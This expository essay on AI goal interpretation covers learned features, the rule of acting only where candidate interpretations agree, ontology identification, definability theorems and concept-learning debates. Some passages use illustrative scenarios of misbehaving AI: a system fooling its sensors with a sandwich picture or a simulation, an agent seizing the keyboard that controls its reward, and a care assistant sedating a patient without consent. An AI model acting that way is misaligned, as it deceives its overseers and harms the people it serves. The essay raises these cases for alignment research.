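# Goal interpretations limited to the concepts a model has learned

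## Goals, learned features and acting where interpretations agree

Goal interpretation is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Instructions and training examples rarely settle what a goal means in every situation a system may meet. Several researchers have therefore proposed that a system keep multiple interpretations of its goal, act only where all of them permit it, and otherwise stop or ask a person. But these interpretations may all be functions of the same features learned in training, which may leave out something the goal depends on.

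### Utility functions, world models and learned ontologies

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, uses the term for goals in general, regardless of the mechanism that pursues them. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve it for objectives defined in terms of the elements of an agent's own world model, as opposed to a reward signal that the agent receives as input. The narrower sense is more useful here.

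A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what its actions will lead to. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the usual design. An encoder (a neural network) turns a camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor takes that latent state and a possible action and outputs the next latent state, so running it N times gives a forecast N steps ahead. The planner then scores the final latent state against an encoded goal and looks for the plan with the best score. The planner works only with these numbers, not with the physical blocks, robot arms or people, so any goal that steers the planning must be a function of the numbers.

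A model can represent a quantity more coarsely than the goal requires, as Hara and Suzuki (2026) show in *Supervise What Decides Success*. They examined four latent world models for robot manipulation, where plans are ranked only by distance in latent space. On a block-stacking task, a trial succeeded only if the robot's hand ended within 2 cm of its position in the goal. Linear regression recovered the hand position from the main model's latent state with a median error of 3.2 cm, and the other three models also missed the tolerance. A plan that succeeds and a plan that narrowly fails can therefore get almost the same score. Training the main model to retain the hand position cut the error to 0.14 cm, but this alone did not raise the success rate. Training it to retain both the hand and object positions raised the rate by about 5 percentage points from a baseline of 30%. The evidence is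 limited because linear regression can miss information that a more complex readout would find, and most of the comparisons rest on one training run per model.

A planner can also fail when its learned features contain the information it needs. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in a two-room navigation task, a simple readout of position from the latent state had a correlation of 0.99 with true distance, while the latent distance that the planner minimised had a correlation of only 0.43. Over long distances, moving away from the goal could improve a plan's score. Scoring plans with a different function of the same features might fix this kind of fault, but not one caused by features that lack the needed information.

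In computer science, as Pärnpuu notes, an "ontology" is the way a particular system represents reality, so a learned ontology is the set of features and relations in which a trained model represents the world. Let the feature map φ take each world state s to the model's description of it, φ(s). Any goal that the agent can plan with has the form g(φ(s)), where g is some function of the model's features. Choosing g by hand is hard. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out that a programmer who assigns utilities directly to states must be able to understand the ontology, and may not be able to understand one that an agent has learned from experience.

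One way around this is to define the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which remain the same kind of data when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

Taylor and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong with proxies, and of how much then hangs on φ. The goal is to get a sandwich into a room. They take a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, compress each state into a short list of features φ(S), and define utility by closeness to G:

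U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

In state A the system has put a sandwich in the room. In state B it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. U ranks A above B only if φ describes the two differently. The descriptions will plausibly differ if φ keeps whatever helps predict future observations, because moving the camera would expose the picture. But in state C the system has unplugged its sensors and connected them to a simulation that delivers exactly the observations a real sandwich would. Then φ(C) may equal φ(A), in which case every function of φ gives the two states the same value. Taylor and colleagues suggest, as an untested direction for research, restricting φ to features that change slowly, so that φ(C) would have to stay close to the value of φ just before the switch, when the deception was still detectable.

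### The diamond maximizer

The complexity of human values may not be the only reason goals are hard to specify. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* is a thought experiment meant to remove that complexity. (Arbital was a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for explaining problems in AI safety.) The task is to write a program that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as physically possible. The amount of diamond is defined precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons.

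Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two remaining difficulties. The designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is (unknown substrate). Or they may know what diamond is but not where to find it in the agent's model (unknown representation). Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a model's representation corresponds to the things a goal is about. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) adds that the method has to keep working when the model changes. A related problem is getting a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses it for models whose cameras someone may have tampered with.

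Unknown representation is easiest to see in a version of AIXI whose hypotheses about the world are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory data. A program that predicts well may contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the room, but the variables that represent carbon aren't labeled, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in an arbitrary program's model of the world.

To illustrate the problem of an unknown substrate, Arbital imagines programmers who know atomic physics but have never heard of nuclear physics. They let the agent consider only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. In every such hypothesis, the program can find the carbon atoms and count the ones bonded to four others, so the goal of maximising diamond is well defined. The agent then runs in our universe, where atoms have parts. The simplest hypothesis still open to it is that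 an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. The agent therefore tries to maximise diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, and it is unclear what it would do to ours.

The agent in this story is uncertain about the world, considers a huge number of hypotheses and updates on evidence correctly. None of that helps, because every hypothesis describes a universe made of classical atoms, and adding more hypotheses of this kind would not change that.

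A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem is an artifact of the toy example, whose goal is so simple that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point at the diamond in it, which everyone agrees is a dead end. The commenter argues that a system that had learned what a word refers to from its perceptions could use the same mechanism again after its model of physics changed. This seems right as a criticism of hand-coded goals, but it does less to address the problem of missing features. If a system learns what "diamond" refers to, its goal is still some function of what its model represents, unless its designers define the goal over perceptions alone, in which case a good enough picture of a diamond would satisfy it.

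De Blanc described an earlier form of the problem, which he called an "ontological crisis". When an agent replaces the ontology over which its utility function is defined with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent told to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature specified by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, that ontology may contain no atoms for the goal to refer to. De Blanc proposes mapping the new states back to the old ones, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible, and applying the old utility function through the map. He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor, and which discovers that the corridor has five positions instead of four. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end. He acknowledges that the method is ad hoc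 and intractable for large ontologies.

An ontological crisis begins when the model improves and its old goal has to be translated into its new ontology. Missing features can cause problems without any such change, because a model's ontology may be too poor to express the intended goal from the start, and may stay that way.

### Candidate interpretations and the agreement rule

A candidate interpretation is one proposed reading of the goal, written as a function g of the model's features, so its value for a state s is g(φ(s)). There are usually several candidates, because a finite set of examples fits more than one function. The standard illustration is a parable about a neural network that the US army supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training photographs, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so brightness fitted the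 examples as well as tank type did, and the network learned to detect brightness.

The same thing happens with less contrived data. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes that a training set of house cats and dogs doesn't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat. Soares considers a training set with high ratings for happy people and low ratings for suffering people. One simple generalisation is that anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness is valuable, including animatronic dolls. Plausibly, nobody would think to include the dolls as a negative example.

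A system could pick the most probable interpretation of its goal, or average over all the candidates. When a search for "diamond" in the system's model turns up several matches, Arbital recommends that the system ask its programmers instead of averaging, especially if the matches call for different strategies. This leads to the agreement rule, under which the system takes an action only if every candidate that fits what it has seen so far gives the predicted outcome a value that reaches some threshold. Otherwise it asks or does nothing.

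The best-developed method related to this rule is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. MIRI describes it as a game in which the learner holds a set of hypotheses and receives a new example each round. The learner can either give an answer, losing the game if it is off by more than a tolerance ε, or output the symbol ⊥ to mark the example as ambiguous and receive its label. It outputs ⊥ when the predictions of hypotheses that have done well so far differ by more than ε, and it drops hypotheses as labels come in. For example, a learner with the hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" would output ⊥ for a bright photograph of an American tank, because the two hypotheses would conflict. For small finite sets of hypotheses and some simple linear ones, the learner can win with high probability while outputting ⊥ only a limited number of times.

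Acting only where interpretations agree is appealing because a wrong interpretation does no harm as long as a right one is on the list to block the action. A forum post on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gives an example in which an agent has two hypotheses about where its rewards come from, the satisfaction of its operators or the keys pressed on a certain keyboard. Suppose the agent gives the keyboard hypothesis a weight of 90%, and a plan to seize the keyboard scores +10 on that hypothesis and −50 on the other. The weighted average is +4, so an averaging agent goes ahead. Under the agreement rule, the −50 stops it, even though the agent thinks the operator hypothesis is probably false.

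*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a worst-case version. Its agent keeps its most probable world models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It also sometimes defers to a mentor. In the keyboard example, the agent would keep both hypotheses with β at 95%, but at 85% it would keep only the keyboard hypothesis and lose the protection.

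A cautious system can end up unable to act. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* compares the policy to a personal assistant who, when confused or torn, does only what is clearly good in all respects or, better, stops and asks. It concedes that freezing forever whenever every option looks bad is not a strategy. Asking can also go badly. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest. The system also has to know whom to ask. Arbital notes that if the system's goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, a change of physics could leave it unable to find any.

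These problems arise when the system asks too much. The more serious worry is that it will not ask when it should. The protection works only if a right candidate is among those considered, an assumption known as realizability, and MIRI counts this among the main problems with KWIK learning. Candidates built from the model's features cannot represent anything those features omit. If the intended goal depends on something missing, no candidate can block an action because of it. When the candidates agree, the system then proceeds as if its designers wanted the action.

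## What it means for a model to lack a concept

In the strictest sense, a model lacks a concept when two states of the world differ in intended value but the model represents them identically. Two states s and t are indistinguishable to the model when its feature map φ gives φ(s) = φ(t). The feature map therefore sorts all possible states into groups, and anything the model computes about a state depends only on the state's group.

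Suppose a care assistant, a system that helps look after patients, has a model with only two features. The feature c is 1 if the patient is calm and 0 if not, and k is 1 if staff kept to the day's care schedule and 0 if not. Neither feature records consent. Let U(s) be the value of state s under the intended goal.

| State | What happens | Features (c, k) | Intended value U |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | The patient agrees to sedation and receives it | (1, 1) | +1 |
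| s2 | The patient receives sedation without agreeing | (1, 1) | −10 |
| s3 | No sedation, and the patient is agitated | (0, 1) | 0 |

The proof that no candidate interpretation can match these values takes two lines:

1. If φ(s) = φ(t), then g(φ(s)) = g(φ(t)) for every function g, because g receives the same input both times.
2. So if U(s) ≠ U(t), no g can equal U on both states.

Every candidate the assistant can form therefore gives sedation with consent and sedation without it the same value. This holds whatever that value is, and whether g is a one-line rule or a network with a billion parameters. Conversely, if U gives indistinguishable states the same value, a lookup table from features to intended values is a g that reproduces U exactly. So a goal is representable if and only if it is constant within each group of indistinguishable states.

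Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour, has a similar structure. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the "ambiguity" of a function as the way it partitions its inputs, grouping those that produce the same output. Their inputs are reward functions, and the output is often a policy. If two reward functions lead to the same policy, one cannot tell them apart, however long one watches the person. They also prove that if a mistaken assumption undermines inference from some intermediate object, it undermines inference from anything computed from that object. The two-line proof works the same way, since any states that φ merges stay merged in every function of φ.

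Representability depends on which states can occur. If nobody in the training data sedates a patient without consent, s2 is absent, and the candidate with g(1, 1) = 1 and g(0, 1) = 0 fits the intended goal perfectly. Once s2 occurs, that candidate is wrong by 11. Representability also depends on how much φ covers. Whether a patient consented is a fact about the past, so a state has to include its history, and φ has to include any memory or log that the model carries forward. An assistant that kept a transcript of the patient agreeing would describe s1 and s2 differently, so the example would not apply to it.

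### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

Logicians have long used this argument to show that one term cannot be defined by others. The Italian logician Alessandro Padoa set it out in 1900. A theory does not define a term if two interpretations both make the theory true and agree on every other term, but disagree on this one. If the theory did define the term, any two such interpretations that agreed on the other terms would also agree on this one.

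The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the method to truth in arithmetic. It assigns every sentence of arithmetic a code number, adds a predicate "true" to the language, and adds an axiom for each sentence stating that its number is "true" if and only if the sentence holds. These axioms don't determine whether "true" applies to numbers that code no sentence. Two interpretations can therefore agree on all of arithmetic but differ on whether such a number is "true", so the axioms don't define the predicate.

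In the care example, s1 and s2 are the two interpretations. They agree on "calm" and "schedule kept" but disagree on "consented", so consent cannot be defined in terms of the other two. The theory here is the set of constraints that all possible states obey. A constraint that ruled out s2 would change the answer, because "calm" would then be true only in the one remaining state with consent. That would be a bad definition of consent, but the remaining states would contain no counterexample.

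Padoa's method only proves that definitions don't exist. Evert Willem Beth proved the converse in 1953 for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", where the quantifiers range over individuals. If no such pair of interpretations exists, the theory implies an explicit definition, meaning a formula that uses only the other terms and applies to exactly the right things. (Alfred Tarski had treated the corresponding case in type theory in 1935, according to nLab's *Beth definability theorem*.)

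As van Benthem (2026) points out in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, one can always find some ad hoc function, such as the lookup table, within a given space of states, but Beth's theorem supplies one definition that works across all interpretations of the theory. He finds the same condition in several parts of philosophy. Mental facts, for instance, supervene on physical facts if no two situations can differ mentally without differing physically. He also applies the condition to questions, where one set of questions implies another question if having all the answers to the set gives an answer to the other question. For example, knowing whether the patient is calm and whether staff kept the schedule doesn't tell us whether the patient consented.

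The theorem fails for second-order languages, which also quantify over properties, and for some of the languages in which computer scientists write ontologies. In these languages, the other terms can determine what a concept applies to even when no formula in the language defines it.

### Three senses of lacking a concept

People who say that a model lacks a concept may mean that φ erases the distinction, that φ preserves it but no permitted function recovers it, or that a permitted function would recover it but the procedure that generates candidates never produces that function. The concept is missing from the candidates in all three cases, but the cases support claims of very different strength.

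Erasure supports the strongest claim that a model lacks a concept. If φ(s1) = φ(s2), the two-line proof shows that no candidate interpretation based on φ can distinguish s1 from s2, regardless of how the system generates candidates or how much data it has. Distinguishing them requires changing φ, for example by adding a sensor or feature.

Erasure may also be rarer inside neural networks than one would expect. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that an untrained transformer, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely gives different inputs different internal states if its numbers have unlimited precision. They argue that this seems close to true in practice. Strict erasure is therefore unlikely when two states of the world give such a model different inputs. It is much more likely to happen before the model, when two states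 produce the same input. If a care assistant received only a heart rate and a list of completed tasks, no layer could recover whether the person had consented. The simulated sandwich of Taylor and colleagues is another example.

When φ preserves the distinction, whether the model "lacks" the concept depends on which functions the designers allow as candidates. Suppose a better-equipped assistant has two extra features. The feature q is 1 if the nurse asked "Do you refuse?" and 0 if the nurse asked "Do you agree?", while a is 1 if the patient said yes and 0 if the patient said no. The patient has consented when exactly one of q and a is 1. The information is all there, but suppose that candidates must be linear, so that each is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With c and k held at 1, every linear g satisfies

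g(q=0, a=0) + g(q=1, a=1) = g(q=0, a=1) + g(q=1, a=0)

The intended values are −10 and −10 on the left, and +1 and +1 on the right. A linear candidate would need both sides to have the same sum, but the sums are −20 and 2, so no linear candidate works. Allowing the product of q and a as an extra term fixes the problem without changing φ.

The same thing happens in description logics, a family of languages for writing ontologies. *Living Without Beth and Craig* (2020) describes, in abstract symbols, an ontology in which a concept applies to something exactly when a single individual stands in two given relations to it. For example, the concept might apply to patients whose doctor is also their guardian. The facts about who is whose doctor and who is whose guardian settle which patients these are, but in a whole family of description logics, no formula that uses only those two relations can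 define the concept. One can write that a patient has a doctor and has a guardian, but not that they are the same person. These logics lack a property that *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) calls "projective Beth definability". A logic with this property can define any concept that the chosen vocabulary fixes.

A claim of this kind is therefore only as strong as the reasons for restricting the class. If designers permit only linear candidates because those are easy to inspect, the concept is missing because of that choice, which they could change. Researchers can easily mistake this case for erasure in experiments that rely on a linear readout, such as Hara and Suzuki's.

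The weakest claim is that the procedure never proposes certain candidates. Suppose the assistant has a feature for a signed consent form, and every sedation in its training data came with a signed form. A rule that ignores the form fits the examples as well as a longer rule that uses it, so a procedure that prefers short rules may never propose the longer one. This outcome depends on the procedure, the dataset and the computing budget, and a single training example of sedation without a form might change it.

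Searches can fail even when the right function provably exists. Van Benthem notes that an explicit definition may be so unwieldy that agents with limited powers can't use it. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tried to show that a small network copies its first input to an intermediate step. Their success rate stayed at about 50% with every kind of function they tried, including the most flexible. Further tests suggested that the network did preserve the first input and that the function they were fitting was too small to use it. Someone who ran only the main experiment could easily have concluded that the network had lost this information.

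These differences matter for the agreement rule because if φ erases a distinction, every candidate is guaranteed to omit it. If φ preserves the distinction, a system with a wider class of candidates or a better search might include one under which s2 is objectionable.

### Can a powerful decoder supply the concept itself?

One response is to allow any function as a decoder (a function that reads a concept out of the features), so that a model lacks only the concepts that φ erases. But a powerful enough decoder may itself compute a concept that people then credit to the model.

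Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, first met this problem with probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal state. A complex enough probe can memorise the property, so its success is weak evidence of what the network encodes. Researchers tried limiting how much a probe could memorise, or measuring how its accuracy grew with its complexity, but they never settled how complex a probe should be.

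Causal abstraction was meant to improve on probing by testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The researcher starts with an algorithm that the network might be carrying out and runs the network on two inputs. They then copy the part of the internal state thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables from one run into the other. If the network carries out the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm's output would if the same variable were swapped. Because a variable is seldom stored in its own set of neurons, the researcher first fits an "alignment map", a reversible function that re-expresses the internal state so that the variable has its own coordinates.

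Sutter and colleagues prove that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable
- every layer preserves the input
- at every layer, some internal state would produce each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
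- the network solves the task

In experiments, flexible maps could succeed even without the last condition. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The language models tested had 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

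A network with random weights has learned nothing about sentences, so the concept must have come from the map. But the map could work only because the network gave different sentences different internal states. No map can separate two sentences that produce the same state, so the proof about indistinguishable states still holds. But if every function is permitted as a map, a model "has" a concept whenever φ has not erased it.

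A candidate that gives s1 and s2 the right values is a right candidate, even if the decoder built the whole concept itself. The source of the concept therefore doesn't matter for representability, but it matters a great deal for how the designers get such a candidate. A decoder that builds the concept of consent from scratch needs examples of sedation with and without consent, so somebody must already have thought of the distinction. The decoder may also learn something that holds only for those examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their map on different sets of names, it failed to generalise.

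*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats generalisation as the main test. It compares the theorem to the "triviality" arguments that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made against loose definitions of when a physical system carries out a computation. It keeps the loose definition, but counts a computational description as a good explanation only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child learns a game that involves comparing shapes and comparing faces. If the child really represents sameness, they should also manage when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. Similarly, a decoder trained on spoken agreement in the care assistant should also recognise consent given by a nod, if the model can tell a nod from a shake of the head.

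The usual safeguard is to permit only linear decoders. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this is not enough to establish that a network uses a concept. They imagine a language model that correctly matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects. They then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model does. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction in the internal state that controls the verb. Interventions through the map then make it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". Using linear maps, they also found such "parasite features" in trained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

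A candidate interpretation could legitimately use that idle neuron, because the neuron's value differs between states. If a linear decoder can recover a distinction, that is therefore decent evidence that φ preserves it but poor evidence that the model reasons with it. In the care example, the assistant might have an internal signal that tracks consent but doesn't affect how it predicts a patient's reactions.

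### Measuring how much is missing

So far a goal has been either representable or not. Van Benthem describes a spectrum, from cases where one set of variables completely determines another to cases where it places no constraint on it, with correlation in between. To place a goal on this spectrum, suppose that states occur with known probabilities, and score each candidate by its mean squared error. Let m(φ) = E[U|φ], the average intended value of the states that share a given description. Then

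E[(U − g(φ))²] = E[Var(U|φ)] + E[(m(φ) − g(φ))²]

Squaring U − g = (U − m) + (m − g) gives (U − m)², (m − g)² and a cross term. Within a group of indistinguishable states, m − g is constant and U − m averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero. Since (U − m)² doesn't depend on g, the best candidate is g = m. The remaining error, E[Var(U|φ)], can't be reduced using those features.

In the care example, suppose s1 and s2 are equally likely among states with features (1, 1). The best candidate gives them both (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. This is off by 5.5 for each state, so the variance is 5.5² = 30.25. State s3 has its own description, so it adds no error. If all three states are equally likely, the irreducible error is two thirds of 30.25, or about 20.2.

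The second term on the right covers the other two senses of lacking a concept. It consists of the distance between m and the best permitted function, plus the extra error from a search that finds a worse one. The assistant with the features q and a shows why it helps to separate these sources of error. If all four combinations of question and answer are equally likely, the best linear candidate ignores both features and gives every sedation −4.5, for an error of 30.25. The error is the same as before, but now none of it is irreducible, and a richer class of functions would remove it all. With enough test data, the measured error of any candidate gives an upper limit on the irreducible error. A low error therefore shows that little is missing on average, while a high one could have any of the three causes.

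The average can also hide rare but serious harms. If a share p of sedations have consent, the best value for (1, 1) is 11p − 10 and the variance is 121p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the best value is +0.89 and the variance is only about 1.2, even though sedating someone without consent is still just as bad. A candidate fitted to those records would be badly wrong in a ward where half the patients had not consented. A worst-case measure does not depend on p. Any single value a candidate gives to both s1 and s2 differs from the intended value of at least one of them by 5.5 or more, which is half the gap between the two intended values.

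## Whether a missing concept can be built from the features a model has

A few features can be combined into a great many concepts, so it may seem unlikely that a capable model lacks many. Two yes-or-no features, such as the care assistant's "calm" and "schedule kept", give four possible descriptions. A yes-or-no concept applies to some of these and not others, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such concepts. Ten features give 1,024 descriptions and 2^1024 concepts, a number with 309 digits. A large neural network has thousands of features, most of which can take many values.

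But the number of concepts the features cannot express grows even faster. Suppose the world contains one more yes-or-no fact, such as consent, that the features don't record. Each of the M descriptions then covers two kinds of state, so there are 2^(2M) concepts, and the features can express only 2^M of them. Two features can express 16 of 256 concepts, and ten can express one in 2^1024.

The important question is whether a model can build the concepts that people care about. Counting concepts doesn't settle this either way, because most of the concepts counted are arbitrary collections of states that nobody would choose as a goal. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about a similar question, whether children can build adult concepts out of the ones they start with.

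### Fodor's argument against concept learning

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people cannot learn most of their concepts. He summarised the argument in three steps at a symposium, whose transcript appears in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005):

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them.
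2. A learner has to state these hypotheses in concepts they already have. So nobody can learn a primitive concept (one that isn't made of other concepts) this way, because they would need it to state the right hypothesis.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

Fodor concluded that people don't learn most of their concepts. If "dog" were short for some combination of simpler concepts, a child could assemble it from those, but Fodor thought that few everyday concepts break down like this. Most of his critics attacked that last claim.

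By 2005 Fodor had decided that he didn't need the third step. Suppose "bachelor" does mean "unmarried man". To test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, a learner has to think about being an unmarried man, and Fodor held that anyone who can do that already has the concept. He concluded that people can't learn even the concepts that have definitions. He added that these concepts need not be innate, since people might acquire them in some way other than learning, as young birds imprint on a parent.

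Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, give a counterexample to this stronger version. A dancer who missed a class watches the others practise a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She corrects her idea of the sequence after each viewing until only one move is missing. When she notices that move, she puts together the concept of the whole dance for the first time. All her evidence for the concept came before she first had it in mind, so her learning it is not circular. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) adds that a learner who generates hypotheses at random can hit on the right one by luck, without having been able to think of it beforehand.

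These replies seem right about concepts made of parts. They also support the objection that missing concepts are rare, since they show that a learner can form new combinations by testing hypotheses. But they don't show how a learner could acquire a concept that can't be built from the parts it has.

### Carey's placeholders

The psychologist Susan Carey proposed such a route in her book *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). In her account (Carey 2011, *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*), the learner first picks up a set of new symbols and the relations between them. These symbols start as placeholders with little or no meaning of their own. The learner then uses analogies and thought experiments to match the symbols' structure to things the learner can already represent, which gives the symbols meaning. Carey calls this process "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

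Her main example is counting. Infants can track up to three or four individual objects and estimate larger quantities, but their estimates are too rough to tell 10 from 11. Neither ability lets them represent exactly ten. American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, when the list means no more to them than "a, b, c". They learn what "one" means, then "two" some seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". Finally they notice that moving to the next word goes with adding one object, and infer that this holds for the rest of the list. The process takes one and a half to two years.

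In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) accepts Fodor's claim that most word-sized concepts are primitive but denies his other two steps. Some learning involves no choice between hypotheses. For example, an animal that feels sick after eating a new food once will avoid that food from then on. She also thinks bootstrapping produces new primitives that the learner could not have defined using the old ones.

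In his later version of the argument, Fodor says that to infer that the next number word always stands for one more, a child must be able to think that thought, and so must already have the concepts in it. The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor in *Innate and Learned* (2014), arguing that bootstrapping can bring a concept into use, but only by presupposing the expressive power that Carey thinks it creates. As Carey describes Rey's terms, a person "possesses" a concept if some course of development could lead them to use it, and "manifests" it if they can use it now. She replies that nobody would deny that babies possess the concept of a quark in this sense. What a child can learn next depends on the concepts they manifest.

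### Fixed features and further training

The distinction between possessing and manifesting a concept applies well to neural networks. The feature map is φ(s) = h_w(x(s)), where x(s) is the input the model receives in state s and h_w is the network with weights w. A trained network manifests the functions of φ it can compute with its current weights, and it possesses, in Rey's sense, any function it could represent with some choice of weights.

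When a system searches for interpretations of its goal, the weights usually stay fixed and only g varies. Fodor's second step is then true by construction, whatever its merits as psychology, because every hypothesis is a function of the existing features φ. His third step isn't needed. The system can combine features in elaborate ways, propose combinations at random or introduce new symbols as placeholders, but any meaning a symbol gets is still a function of φ, so none of these methods can restore a distinction that φ erases.

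Carey's account fits better when further training changes w. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights bit by bit to reduce the network's errors, and the new features need not be functions of the old ones. The network can come to represent distinctions that it previously missed, which matters for goals whether or not it counts as an increase in expressive power. A follower of Rey could say it doesn't, because the space of possible weights was there all along and training only picks a point in it.

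Both sides should accept that retraining can't recover a distinction the inputs have lost, because if x(s1) = x(s2), then φ(s1) = φ(s2) for every choice of w. Carey describes a similar limit in a curriculum that teaches children to separate weight from density. Many children begin with a single notion of heaviness and believe that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. The teacher uses thought experiments (if one grain of rice weighs zero grams, how can fifty grains weigh something?), but also has the children weigh a fingerprint on a sensitive balance, which gives them a measurement they could not have made by hand.

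Even when the inputs differ, training will produce the missing feature only if something rewards it. Children get the list of number words from adults who already understand counting. Scientists sometimes form new concepts without such help. Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever in the sun moved the planets, and filled in its meaning through analogies with light and magnetism. Carey counts this as bootstrapping too, and notes that it took Kepler years. A model might in principle do the same for a concept its designers never thought to teach, but training would have to reward the search.

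### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

Donald Davidson's 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" gives a more general reason to doubt that any mind could have concepts wholly unlike ours. Davidson argued that we have grounds for thinking a creature speaks a language only if we can interpret some of what it utters. To do that, we start from what the speaker seems to be responding to, and we have to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs about it are true by our own standards. Otherwise we could make the words mean anything. He also argued that we could not make sense of a set of beliefs that was largely true but untranslatable, because our grasp of truth depends on translation into a language we understand.

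Even if this is right and applies to artificial systems, it requires only broad agreement. Davidson discussed partial failures of translation, and argued that there is no sharp line between having a different concept and having the same concept but different beliefs. He didn't claim that every word in one language has an equivalent in another.

The children Carey describes plausibly have a local gap. An adult can follow most of what they say about objects, but no single adult word translates their notion of heaviness, which is neither weight nor density. Carey holds that such mismatches are always local, and that adults can learn to use the child's notion with some effort. The care assistant's gap is also local, because "calm" and "schedule kept" translate well and only consent is missing. Davidson's point about concepts and beliefs doesn't make this case unclear, because one can compare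 φ(s1) with φ(s2) without interpreting anything the assistant says.

### Natural latents

There are also reasons to expect different minds to share concepts. Some alignment researchers hold the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that the world has a structure many different minds will find useful to represent. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept must be expressible in another's terms.

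Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that they don't observe directly. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent once one knows the latent:

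P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The latent therefore accounts for everything that connects the two observations. The second condition, redundancy, is that either observation alone determines the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a "natural latent". The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example, because any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and chunks far enough apart have nothing else in common.

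The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof is short:

- Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can only be always equal if they are constant. So each value of Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's.
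- Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ tells us nothing more about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. That is the redundancy condition.

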